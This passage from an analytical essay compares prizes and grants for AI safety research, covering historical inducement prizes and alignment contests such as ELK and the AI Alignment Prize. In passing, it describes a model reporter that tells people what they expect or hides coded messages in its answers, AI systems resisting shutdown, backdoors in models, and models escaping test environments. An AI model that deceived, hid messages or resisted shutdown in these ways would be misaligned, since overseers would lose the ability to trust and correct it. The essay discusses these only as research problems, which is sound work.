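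It is harder to tell how much new work the grants caused. Neither Kahn nor Ben Saudek, an undergraduate who got $3,000, took up corrigibility because of the fund. Kahn was already studying it for a graduate thesis and had been in touch with Harms since March, and Saudek had spent the summer writing about it. The money does let Kahn work on it full-time. Hudson received a $20,000 grant for a new research group as well as the prize, partly as a vote of confidence that might encourage larger funders.

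Paying in advance also meant judging many weak proposals without a finished paper to check. The applicants asked for about $2.5 million in total, and Harms thought that about three quarters of the applications had little promise. Many showed obvious signs of AI writing, and some cited Harms's own theory of corrigibility in ways that suggested the applicant hadn't really read it. Harms became suspicious of such applications, but acknowledged that this makes it harder to fund a brilliant outsider who doesn't know how to write a good application.

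Harms used Anthropic's model Claude for a second opinion on 93 of the applications, giving it a draft of the fund's criteria. The two initially agreed on 73% of them, slightly less often than Harms would have agreed with a program that always answered "not promising". When they disagreed about whether an application was promising, Harms usually adopted Claude's assessment after another look. The whole exercise took about 13 hours, so it was a quick way to catch mistakes, though it can't show whether either of them was right about the research.

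The fund attracted more than 100 applications to work on corrigibility, a neglected problem, but few covered its most neglected parts, including some of the most speculative work. According to *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, almost nobody proposed philosophical work, mathematical theories of corrigibility or research on how corrigibility might affect the welfare of AI systems. Wang and Liu's project was an exception. The fund may have contributed to this gap, because its announcement warned that it was unlikely to fund very esoteric theory or work that doesn't fit current machine learning.

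None of the eight grants is old enough to judge by its results. Manifund lists a hoped-for total of more than $60,000 for the next prizes, which are due in mid-December. By then, researchers will have had several months to begin and finish work with a prize in mind. The fund could learn a good deal by asking each winner when the work started, who paid for it, and whether they would have done it without the chance of a prize.

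## Inducement prizes: how they work and what their history shows

The Corrigibility Research Fund's first prizes mostly went to people who had done the work before they knew anyone would pay for it. For a prize to bring about new work, the funder has to announce it in advance and state what would win.

A target prize goes to whoever reaches a stated goal, usually the first to do so. In 1714, the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude (its east-west position) to within half a degree. In a contest, the prize goes to the best entry. The Royal Agricultural Society of England, for example, gave prizes at its annual shows for the best plough or steam engine. Under a purchase commitment, a funder promises a fixed price for every unit anyone delivers. *Can results-based prizes to private sector incentivize technology adoption by farmers?* describes how the AgResults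 programme paid traders in Nigeria $18.75 for each ton of maize treated against a cancer-causing toxin.

If nobody reaches a target, the funder keeps the money. A contest nearly always has a best entry, so the judges may reward mediocre work. With a purchase commitment, the funder can pay any number of people, but only for something it can count.

### Targets and judges

Judges can disagree about whether an entry has won a prize even when the target is numerical. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, by 1765 none of the commissioners who judged the longitude prize doubted that a timekeeper built by John Harrison had found longitude accurately enough. But they disagreed about whether anyone else could build one that worked as well, and therefore about whether Harrison had discovered a practicable method.

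Entrants also have to trust the sponsor to pay and the judges to be impartial. Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, gives the example of Napoleon, who offered a million francs in 1810 for a machine to spin flax. Philippe de Girard built one and never received the money. A government that doesn't pay gets the invention for nothing, but inventors will take its next offer less seriously. Harrison complained about the judging of the longitude prize because some of the people involved were trying to win it themselves.

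The Royal Agricultural Society judged its contests more carefully, testing harvesters on working farms and using an instrument to measure how much force each plough needed. In 1877 its judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough, then awarded it a year later to an improved model. Judging a plough properly was expensive, even though everyone agreed on what a plough was for. The trials cost about £2,000 a year by 1878, according to *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011), and the expense was a major reason the Society later held fewer contests.

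### How much work a prize buys

Economists often model a prize as a lottery in which people buy tickets with work. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, sets out the standard version. Suppose that n equally able entrants compete for a prize V and care only about their average winnings, which makes them risk-neutral. If one entrant spends x and the others spend S between them, that entrant's chance of winning is x/(x + S), and the expected profit is

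V × x/(x + S) − x

One more dollar of work raises the expected winnings by V × S/(x + S)², so it is worth spending more until this falls to one dollar. Because the entrants are identical, S is (n − 1)x, and each of them spends

x = V(n − 1)/n²

Together they spend V(n − 1)/n, and each expects a profit of V/n². For a prize of $100,000, this gives:

| | 2 entrants | 20 entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Each entrant spends | $25,000 | $4,750 |
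| All entrants together spend | $50,000 | $95,000 |
| Each entrant's chance of winning | 50% | 5% |
| Each entrant's expected profit | $25,000 | $250 |
| Spending by the losers | $25,000 | $90,250 |

With twenty entrants, the funder gets almost as much work as it pays for, but the work is split into small pieces. Maya needed $20,000 to spend six months on her theory, and the $4,750 each entrant would spend covers about six weeks. To get twenty people to spend $20,000 each, the funder would have to offer about $421,000. Smaller efforts may be enough for a puzzle that someone could solve in a few weeks, but all twenty entrants might start work on a hard theory without any of them finishing it.

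If all twenty entrants try the same approach, the losers' $90,250 mostly pays for duplicated work. Other researchers could learn from the failures if entrants try different approaches, but competition gives entrants a reason not to share them. One of Harrison's rivals, Zachariah Williams, believed that an official examiner had stolen his design. According to Khan, Williams then became so secretive that it was difficult to assess what he had achieved.

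In the model, people keep entering until the expected profit, V/n², falls to what they could earn elsewhere. If they could earn $1,000 elsewhere, a $100,000 prize attracts ten people. The number of entrants grows with the square root of the prize, so doubling the prize should attract about 41% more.

Real entrants sometimes spend far more than the model predicts. Brunt and colleagues note that 26 teams spent over $100 million competing for the $10 million X-Prize for suborbital spaceflight. In the model, that spending makes sense only if winning was worth at least $104 million, so either the teams expected fame or future business worth far more than the prize money, or they were too optimistic. A new theory of corrigibility could bring its author some fame, but probably little future business.

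### Why people without savings stay out

The $250 expected profit is an average of two very different outcomes. Someone who spends $4,750 against nineteen rivals has a 5% chance of coming out $95,250 ahead and a 95% chance of losing everything they spent. Suppose a researcher has savings of $10,000, and that for her, halving her money would be as bad as doubling it would be good. This is a common way to model caution. If she enters, her prospects are worth the same to her as a certain

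105,250^0.05 × 5,250^0.95 ≈ $6,100

so entering is as bad as throwing away $3,900. Spending less on her entry wouldn't help enough. Against nineteen rivals who each spend $4,750, anyone this cautious should stay out altogether unless they have about $450,000.

Cornes and Hartley (2008) show in *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests* that when a large contest includes people with different attitudes to risk, competition drives out all but the least cautious. Caution also usually reduces the total amount of work. A prize for alignment theory would therefore tend to attract people with savings, a salary or a taste for risk, and there is no reason to think they are the best theorists.

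A funder can reduce this problem by paying in stages, or by letting investors fund entrants in return for a share of the prize, as they would with an impact certificate. Either way, entrants receive some of the money before anyone knows the result, as with a grant.

### The longitude prize was partly a grant programme

In 1714 Parliament offered £20,000, more than 600 years of a skilled tradesman's wages, according to AIP's *Book spotlight* (2025). Yet the commissioners, later known as the Board of Longitude, did not meet as a group until 1737. Before then they had individually rejected over a hundred poor proposals, according to Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022).

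The Board of Longitude finally met to give Harrison money to develop a clock that would keep time at sea. It then paid him about £500 every three or four years, which Royal Museums Greenwich describes as "in effect research grants". He had received about £6,000 by the time the Board paid him another £7,500 in 1765. Khan points out that nobody ever officially won the longitude prize.

By 1714 astronomers and clockmakers already knew the main ways to solve the longitude problem, which Isaac Newton called "true in the theory, but difficult to execute". Harrison used an accurate clock, while the astronomer Tobias Mayer worked out tables of the moon's movements that sailors could use instead. Mayer was born nine years after Parliament offered the prize, and he sent his results to Britain only after his friends repeatedly urged him to. Works in Progress concludes that prizes are better at encouraging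 people to refine known methods than at producing new ideas, and that the advertised sum had little effect in this case.

Burton and Nicholas (2017) think better of the longitude prize. In *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, a study of marine clock inventors, they argue that the prize drew in key inventors and that the progress payments helped finance their research. A 2015 version of the study, summarised by Nicholas (2015), found no systematic link between the timing of those payments and the number of inventors or patents. Quite possibly, the prize interested Harrison in the problem and the grants kept him working on it for thirty years. But he had apparently been tinkering with clocks for over a decade before he approached the Board, and Spain, Venice and Holland had earlier offered large rewards without getting a solution.

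### A century of prizes for farm machinery

The Royal Agricultural Society's records are better evidence of what prizes usually do than any one famous prize, because they cover 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards between 1839 and 1939. The Society normally announced its prizes a year ahead. Brunt and colleagues sorted the machines into twelve categories and looked at whether a category attracted more entries, and more patents, in years when it had more medals or prize money.

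Doubling the prize money in a category increased entries by about 7%, and each extra medal increased them by 12%. The effect of money was much weaker than the 41% in the lottery model, probably because money was a small part of what a winner gained. The average cash prize covered only about a third of the price of a single machine. Winners could also advertise that the Society had approved their machine, which helped them to sell it.

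There is less evidence that the prizes led to inventions. Over the whole century, they had no statistically detectable effect on the number of patents. An effect appears only between 1856 and 1872, when the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle. Those years provide the best test because the Society couldn't offer prizes for whatever was already improving quickly.

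| Change in a category's prizes, 1856–1872 | Change in patents | Change in patents that owners paid £50 to renew |
|---|---|---|
| One more medal of any kind | +8% | +18% |
| One more gold medal | +12% to +16% | +23% |

Doubling the money raised the number of patents by less than 1%. The figures for renewed patents are uncertain because they change when Brunt and colleagues take prize money into account. The gold medal estimates are also uncertain, because the Society announced only 16 gold medals in all the years with surviving schedules.

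The cycle also gave inventors a reason to delay. An inventor who knew that harvesters would come up next year might hold back a finished design until then, which would move patents from one year to another without adding any. Inventors may also have switched from other machines. The 2011 working paper found no sign of switching, but the abstract of the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), attributes part of the increase to it.

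Patents also increased among inventors who never entered the Society's contests. Brunt and colleagues suggest that these inventors learned from the prizes which problems were important. If so, a safety funder could get some of the benefit cheaply by publishing a good list of problems and awarding a respected medal. Researchers who couldn't afford to compete would still learn what to work on.

### Attracting entrants and causing discoveries

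Lists of famous prizes make prizes look more successful than they are. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022), which took 10 to 12 hours of research, includes the prize Charles Lindbergh won for flying from New York to Paris. Apart from a group of newspaper prizes with mixed results, it covers 18 prizes. It counted seven as awarded, including the longitude prize, and eleven as still open in August 2022. None of the 18 had expired without a winner, probably because people tend to forget prizes that do.

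The Royal Society of Arts in London offered many prizes that are now forgotten, including a gold medal in 1777 for a way to measure sweetness. Khan found that nobody tried to win it. The society also refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors with valuable ideas patented them instead, and many of the prizes went to minor improvements. Works in Progress presents the same rule as a strength, because it directed money to things that patents neglected, such as lifeboats and a device that replaced child chimney sweeps. The more favourable view seems right for safety theory. Theorists usually have nothing to patent, so patents would not draw the most valuable ideas away from a prize.

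A prize can produce a winning entry that its sponsor decides not to use. In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. The contest drew about 27,000 entrants, and a team reached the target in 2009. Netflix later decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work needed to use it, partly because its business had changed. Khan wonders whether there were too many entrants. If they had all been equal, as in the lottery model, each would have spent only $37.

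Abt Global, a research and consulting firm, counts hundreds of recent innovation challenges, but few have been studied systematically. The maize scheme in Nigeria is one of the exceptions. Its evaluators surveyed farmers who took part and compared them with similar farmers who did not. This is better than counting entrants, though the two groups may have differed in ways the survey missed.

Several independent companies joined the Nigerian scheme, met its conditions and collected payments. The same happened in only three of the six AgResults projects that Abt Global evaluated, and *When can private sector prizes achieve agriculture development goals?* mentions two projects that closed early. Companies responded best when they expected to keep making money after the payments stopped. In Nigeria the treatment for the maize already existed, so the scheme tested whether payments would get people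 to use it and couldn't show whether payments would have led anyone to invent it.

### Which alignment problems suit a prize?

Some technical safety problems resemble the ones that prizes have handled well. Since 1994, a regular competition called CASP has tested how accurately researchers can predict the shapes of proteins. Works in Progress credits it with dramatic improvements in these predictions, although the winners get little more than prestige. CASP had a clear measure of success, and researchers already had some idea of which methods to try. A contest to find backdoors that the organisers had hidden in AI models would have both advantages. SFF's planned prize for starting safety inspections between AI companies also has a clear target, though it rewards an agreement rather than a discovery.

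The Bréant fund in France offered a prize for curing or preventing cholera. Khan reports that it received many submissions, most of them ineffective or even irrelevant, and that most of the money was still unclaimed well into the twentieth century. The goal was easy to state, but that didn't tell anyone where to start. A prize for a theory of when an AI system will accept correction would have a similar problem, and arguably a worse one, because alignment theorists don't agree on what would count as a solution.

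A 2022 report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, based on about 16 hours of work, considered a very large prize for alignment research. Its author was mildly in favour if someone could do it especially well, but thought the main obstacle was finding the right question. The author expected prizes to suit empirical work better than theory, and warned that entrants would need a clearer standard than the approval of five alignment researchers.

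The same study suggests that large salaries might work better, because they pay for nearly full-time work instead of a few optional hours. For $100,000, a funder could pay five people like Maya for six months each. In the lottery model, a $100,000 prize would get about six weeks of work from each of twenty people, nineteen of whom would go unpaid.

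## Prizes for alignment research and what they produced

Alignment researchers have competed for prizes since 2017, often for much less than the $100,000 in the lottery example. For several of these contests, we can find out who entered, what the judges paid for and what became of the winning ideas.

### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano invited people to publish new ideas about alignment and planned to give $5,000 to the best. Christiano supplied the money. Entries could be technical, philosophical or strategic, and a blog post was enough. The response was "much more than we dared to hope for" (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*), so the organizers paid out three times as much as they had planned. Three more rounds followed.

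| Round | Entries | Paid | Awards | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November to December 2017 | Over 40 | $15,000 | 6 | About $375 |
| January to April 2018 | 37 | $15,000 | 5 | $405 |
| April to June 2018 | 12 | $10,000 | 2 | $833 |
| July to December 2018 | 10 | $20,000 | 4 | $2,000 |

The payments add up to $60,000, although a figure of $50,000 also circulates.

By the last round, the average prize money per entry was about five times what it had been in the first, and there were four awards for ten entries. In the lottery model, where all entrants are equally able, such odds should bring people back, and one reader argued that the number of entries should level off for this reason. But someone who expects to lose to a professional gains nothing when other amateurs drop out. Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Turner won or shared eight of the 17 awards, worth $38,000.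 One participant recalled being discouraged in the second round by how polished the winning entries looked, and suspected that about thirty people had tried early on and given up for the same reason.

The prize did get some work finished. Garrabrant's first winning post classifies the ways that optimising a measurable proxy can go wrong when the proxy differs from the real goal. It had sat in his drafts folder for months, about 20% written, and he said he would probably not have finished it without the prize. Afterwards he began publishing regularly and worked with another researcher to turn the post into a formal paper. Kosoy won the third round with an essay setting out her research agenda. She thought she would have written it much later or not at all without the prize, because she dislikes publishing anything that lacks substantial theorems.

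Other awards went to work that would have been done without the prize. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter won the second round with a 67-page paper on how AI systems can become misaligned. In the comments on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next* (2018), a reader saw no point in rewarding a paper that was already in the works. Another commenter, apparently Christiano, replied that the long-term aim was for people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money. He added that if the judges favoured work the prize had caused, every winner would have to make it look as if the prize had led to their work. The objection is fair, since only the researcher knows what they would have done otherwise, but a sponsor who accepts it cannot tell how much additional research the money produced.

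Another reader noticed that none of the winners seemed to have a full-time occupation outside alignment. Turner replied that he was an exception, since during the third round he was doing coursework and research on molecule design. He had developed his entry in his spare time, at perhaps five to ten hours a week. However, he had started it for an application to the research centre CHAI, so the prize had not prompted the work. He won again in the fourth round, and CHAI (2019) announced the award as the success of a former intern. He is the best example of a newcomer among the winners, and an internship, a university course and two prizes all played some part in his move into alignment research.

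### Why it stopped

In Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (2019), the organisers said that participation had been slowing and that the prize was not worth continuing in its current form. Slepnev, who had suggested ending it, wrote in the comments that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige was a stronger incentive, but that a prize loses prestige as it attracts fewer entries. He thought ten times the money might have brought more entries, but expected most of the extra ones to be bad. The main burden was the organisers' time, and he found it no fun to work on a project that wasn't growing. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons within a month, and readers later asked whether he had ever published them.

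The deadlines also suited ideas that people could work out quickly. The first three rounds each lasted less than three months. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) extended the fourth round to the end of the year because they suspected that two and a half months was too short, but the number of entries fell again. One person who never entered thought that a winning entry would take about a month of work, which was too much to do alongside a full-time job.

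A reader who wanted the AI Alignment Prize to continue argued that the organisers had expected too much too soon. If good researchers are rare, the reader reasoned, the first prizes will go to people who are already established, and that money is, by itself, wasted. Others will work to catch up only once they believe that the rewards will continue, which could take more than a year. The reader therefore wanted sponsors to commit in advance to a long series of prizes, so that people would start on ideas that take six months to develop, but admitted that this would be expensive. The prize ran for 14 months without such a commitment, so its decline doesn't show that one would fail.

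Another proposal was to pay for every entry that passed a quality threshold, in amounts that a productive researcher could live on, minus any salary or grant that had already paid for the work. The deduction would send more of the money to people without other support. Slepnev instead concluded from the discussion that beginners need gradual rewards rather than a high-stakes competition. He suggested a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring, which would be much closer to a grant.

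### Getting a model to report what it knows

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest on one narrow problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In one example, an AI system predicts what a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the diamond. To predict the footage, the system may have to work out that the theft is happening, but a person watching the footage sees nothing wrong. ARC wanted a way to train a "reporter" that would answer questions from what the system knows.

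People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they already know, or think they know. On those questions, a reporter that honestly translates the system's knowledge does no better than one that says what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the person is wrong, which is when an honest answer matters. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of asking such a model whether it is now completely honest. If it has learned to say what people are likely to believe, it answers yes.

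The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treated the problem as a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other looks for a counterexample, a possible world in which the method would produce the wrong reporter. *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the counterexamples that had defeated earlier ideas. A method that survived all of them, forcing ARC to think of a new one, would earn at least $5,000. A promising method that ARC hadn't considered, or one that took a new idea to defeat, could earn $50,000.

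These rules avoided the usual problem with prizes for theory, that people don't agree on what counts as a solution. An entrant needed only to overcome a published list of counterexamples. ARC also answered questions, told people whether a rough outline was likely to qualify, and sometimes posted a new counterexample that later entrants had to overcome. This reduced duplicated work during the contest, whereas in the race to find a way to measure longitude, Zachariah Williams hid his design from his rivals.

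### What $274,000 bought

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, so nobody won the $50,000 prize. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, but most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered. ARC also admitted making many fuzzy judgement calls and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

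One popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI system with some other task, on the theory that honest answers contain the most useful information. ARC first objected that the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. Some entrants addressed this by restricting the reporter to simple, consistent answers. ARC then pointed out that the reporter could hide the code in facts that the footage does not settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC awarded prizes to the entries that it could defeat only with the second objection, and gave at most an honourable mention to those that the first defeated.

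Other entrants wanted to penalise a reporter whose answers changed a lot when the world had changed only a little. ARC replied that the predicting system might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely alters it but can completely change what it describes, so the honest reporter might be penalised.

The winning proposals made the Alignment Research Center (ARC) spell out harder versions of its objections, but none solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, wrote afterwards that nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick. He put the chance of a complete solution at perhaps one in three. ARC's next paper addressed a different question: how to formalise the presumption that quantities are independent unless there is reason to think otherwise. ARC called this an open problem central to its approach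 to ELK, but none of the main groups of contest entries had been about it. So the contest does not seem to have changed ARC's direction much.

ARC also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and it did better on this aim. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people sent in proposals by mid-January alone, and that the awards for that batch totaled $70,000. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 individually and shared another $5,000, later joined ARC. He was new to the problem but was already an AI researcher at OpenAI.

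Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board. He estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours on the problem. He said he had learned enough to find fault with ARC's report but had no solution he was excited about. He wasn't a typical entrant, but a capable outsider could evidently write a prize-winning entry in less than a working week. For the same $274,000, ARC could have paid thirteen people like Maya for six months each. They might have got further with the theory, but ARC would have had to choose them before seeing how they approached it.

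### Prizes for tests

Two other contests asked for entries that were easier to check than theories. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and colleagues ran in 2022, offered $250,000 in prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers could run each submitted task on models of increasing size and see whether performance fell. They awarded eleven of the smallest prizes, $5,000 each, but none of the larger ones, because no task met the standard for them.

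The eleven tasks became a published dataset. Researchers at Google soon tried them on a bigger model and found that on six of them, performance fell at first and then rose again as models grew. The judges had measured the early results correctly, but the finding that won the prizes was partly specific to the models of 2022. The contest did give other researchers tasks they could test within months.

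The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) later ran SafeBench, a competition for new benchmarks, with $250,000 in prize money from Schmidt Sciences. It received nearly a hundred submissions, and eight won, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Three first prizes were worth $50,000 each, and the other five winners shared $100,000. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark measured safety, how beneficial progress on it would be and how easy it was to score, and did not have to guess whether a new approach to alignment would work.

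One of the first prizes went to Cybench, now a standard test of how well language models can carry out cyberattacks. Government institutes had used it on new models before it won, so the prize mostly rewarded work that had already succeeded. The choice was still better informed than most grants, because the judges could see that people wanted the benchmark.

### Prizes for theory and for arguments

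The AI Alignment Awards, announced in late 2022, were again for theoretical work, and offered up to $100,000 for progress on either of two problems. One was how to keep an AI system from pursuing the wrong goal in situations unlike its training, and the other was how to build a capable system that doesn't resist being shut down. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, entered a long proposal on the second. He suggested giving the system no preference between being shut down early and late, so that it would have no reason to interfere with the off switch. Because he already had an academic job, he could keep working on the idea after the contest, and he refined the proposal and trained simple agents with such preferences.

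Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest awarded prizes for arguments rather than research results. It followed a larger contest from the FTX Future Fund, which had offered up to $1.5 million. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, leaving people who had begun writing for that contest with no prize to win. Open Philanthropy gave two first prizes of $50,000 each. One went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who used evidence from financial markets to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who disputed an argument that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable without staying aligned.

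The contest announcement said that an essay could help by changing a judge's best estimate or the shape of their uncertainty. By that standard the essays achieved little. Replying to a question on Open Philanthropy's results post, one of the organisers said that nobody should interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". The judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own views, and a good objection can be worth having even if it fails to persuade. But the organiser also thought that other employees might have picked different winners if they had been judging.

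Alongside the contest, Open Philanthropy awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which participants tried to change one another's minds about existential risk. Open Philanthropy considered the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It had already recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute over three years, so the award added about 1% to that funding and is unlikely to have changed what the institute did next.

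### How the finished contests compare

| Prize | New people | New ideas | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | Turner, though most winners already worked on alignment | Essays that might have stayed unwritten | Kosoy's agenda and a paper based on Garrabrant's post |
| ELK | The most visible success, with many first attempts at the problem | Some new tricks and harder counterexamples | Hilton joined ARC, which took another approach |
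| Inverse Scaling Prize | Little evidence | Eleven tasks | Tests on larger models, which reversed some results |
| AI Alignment Awards | Thornley, from philosophy | A proposal for the shutdown problem | His later theory and experiments |
| SafeBench | Little evidence | Eight benchmarks | Wide use of Cybench |
| AI Worldviews Contest | Writers from economics | Sceptical arguments | Little change in the judges' views |

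The contests for tests produced the work that other people could use soonest. Others can use a benchmark even if its creator leaves the field, but an unfinished theory usually depends on its creator to continue it. Kosoy, Turner and Thornley all continued their research after their contests, but each had a position or a course of study to return to. None of these prizes seems to have supported an unknown theorist for long enough to finish anything difficult.

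The "new people" column is the least reliable because it is based on winners. Nobody has tracked the people behind the 141 ELK proposals that won nothing. Some may have found a career, and others may have given up. In 2019, a participant in the AI Alignment Prize suggested surveying applicants, which would have cost very little.

### Paying for an inspection

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) new prize is far larger and rewards an agreement between companies. It offers $5 million to $20 million for starting "Independently Supervised and Peer-Assisted" inspections, in which one leading AI company helps check another's security before a model's release. The inspectors would look for dangers such as a model leaking from the lab or escaping its closed test environment.

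According to 杨 (2026), *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, each inspection involves three parties. A non-governmental supervisor with auditing expertise initiates the inspection and takes the main responsibility for it. A rival AI company, as the supervisor's contractor, supplies specialists, computing power and AI systems. The third party is the company that agrees to be inspected.

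Jaan Tallinn will put up at least $5 million. He will add up to $5 million more at a rate of one dollar for every two from other funders. If they give $10 million, the total is

$5 million + $5 million + $10 million = $20 million

so three quarters of the largest possible prize depends on other donors, because Tallinn will add his second $5 million only if they give. SFF has set no deadline. Manifund reports that it will tell prospective entrants in advance whether their plans are eligible, and will also consider grants towards the inspections themselves. As with the longitude prize, an auditor might therefore get some of the money before succeeding, which matters because most small auditing groups could not pay for months of negotiation on the chance of a reward.

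It is easier to verify that an inspection happened than that it was thorough. A friendly supervisor and two companies that want good publicity could hold a shallow one. The prize may also pay for something that would partly happen anyway. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. If they do, SFF can't take credit for bringing in independent auditors, but it could still take credit for involving a rival company, whose engineers may know where to look for weaknesses that an outside auditor would miss. However, a company has more reason to keep out a rival's engineers than anyone else.

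For a related purpose, the think tank IFP recommends that a consortium of government and industry use philanthropic money to launch competitions for technology that can verify what AI developers are doing. It also recommends building shared hardware on which to test this technology. The two proposals belong together because judging a competition requires a way to test the entries. The Royal Agricultural Society, for example, could give prizes for ploughs only after working out how to test them.

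### When entries are cheap to write

AI models have made plausible entries much easier to produce, but not much easier for an expert to read. If ARC's judges had spent two hours on each of the 197 ELK proposals, they would have needed 394 hours, or about ten working weeks. Ten times as many entries of the same length would have taken about two years. Contests are more exposed to such an increase than ordinary grant rounds, because the entry is the finished product and entrants don't have to show that they can carry out a plan.

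Little direct evidence yet shows how AI-written entries have affected safety prizes, and the closest comes from applications for funding. Manifund reports that Max Harms's corrigibility fund received many applications that looked AI-written, and that Coefficient Giving's call for founders, Project Tailwind, automatically filters out submissions that appear AI-generated. Such a filter saves time, but it will also reject good ideas from people who used a model to write them up, perhaps because English isn't their first language. It also won't catch a bad idea that someone has rewritten in their own words.

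Two older rules would make it less worthwhile to generate twenty entries and hope that one wins, at least for people who enter under their own names. Neither rule requires anyone to guess who wrote what. In its last round, the AI Alignment Prize accepted only one entry per person. ARC allowed several proposals but warned that it might not pay much more in total than the best one deserved.

A computer can do nearly all the judging when the goal is a numerical score. Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026, asked teams for code that predicts whether an AI system answered a benchmark question correctly. The platform ran the code against answers that the organisers had never released and calculated a Brier score for each system, so a thousand weak entries would have taken the judges almost no time. The organisers still planned to review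 the top submissions by hand. They offered a place on the podium at a workshop and authorship of a paper, which suits people who already have a salary.

Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize* offers a first prize of $20,000 for research on how AI systems treat one another, with a deadline of 1 May 2027. Entrants may submit experiments, predictions, design principles or proposals for institutions, so someone will have to read every entry. The organisers also promise follow-on funding, so a winner with a good beginning may be paid to continue. This addresses one weakness of the earlier theory prizes.

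Judging mathematical work can be partly automated, because researchers can write proofs in a language such as Lean that lets a computer check each step. Suppose a judge needs 20 hours to check a difficult proof and three more to decide whether the theorem is useful for AI safety. Judging fifty entries would take 1,150 hours by hand, but 150 if a computer checked the proofs. No alignment contest has yet published figures on how much time this saves in practice.

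The saving would also vary across a single researcher's work. Kosoy won a prize in the second round for a rigorous treatment of a method to limit the harm from extreme optimisation, and a proof checker could have helped the judges assess it. Her larger prize was for the essay on her research agenda, where the judges had to decide whether she was asking the right questions. The same difficulty would be central to a contest on corrigibility, because an entrant could define the word badly and still prove a theorem about that definition that passes the proof checker.

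## Conflicts of interest and accountability

Even when software can check a proof, a person has to decide whether the theorem matters, and in a field this small that person often knows the author. Evan Hubinger, for example, had mentored Jesse Hoogland before granting $100,000 to the project that became Timaeus. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson calls this the "sweet spot" for regranting, but it is also accurate to say that Hubinger gave somebody else's money to his former student.

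### What a tie is worth

Timaeus named Hubinger as one of its advisers when it announced its launch in October 2023. An adviser wants the organisation to do well, so he is a poor judge of whether it deserves a second grant. But he can also see how it uses the first one, whereas most of Manifund's regrantors had little contact with their grantees after paying them.

A donor can tolerate some favouritism if the private knowledge is good enough. Suppose a stranger who reads applications makes grants worth twice their cost. A regrantor who knows the teams makes grants worth four times their cost when choosing honestly, and worth nothing when doing a friend a favour. If favours take up a share f of the budget, the regrantor still does better as long as

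4 × (1 − f) > 2

so half of the money could go on favours before the donor should have preferred the stranger. If knowing the teams only raises the value from 2 to 2.5, the limit falls to a fifth. Joel Becker's experience, with two of eight grants coming from his network or private knowledge, suggests that the smaller advantage is more realistic. The sum also leaves out people who never apply because they assume the money goes to friends.

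Wise (2023), in *COI policies for grantmakers*, points out that ordinary workplace rules are designed for cases like hiring a brother's company, and don't help much when a whole social circle sees one person as a source of money. Wise suggests that grantmakers disclose when an applicant is a friend or housemate, but not necessarily step aside. Those with closer ties could share what they know and leave the decision to others. Wise also quotes an unnamed funding programme that let people propose grants to friends, employees and even themselves, subject to extra screening, and treated only romantic partners as more or less off limits.

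The Long-Term Future Fund reasoned similarly in the draft policy it published as *Request for Feedback*. It expected to make many grants to people its managers already knew, so it let few conflicts block a grant and promised to be very open about them instead.

Manifund's regrantors disclose their ties publicly, with uneven results. Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure and disclosed that Lightcone was working with Mangla's employer on new projects. Ryan Kidd listed his positions when he backed an analysis of AI safety organisations' impact. According to Manifund's record, he funded only part of it, partly to mitigate his conflict of interest. A partial grant means the project may need a second donor without such ties, though it doesn't make Kidd less biased.

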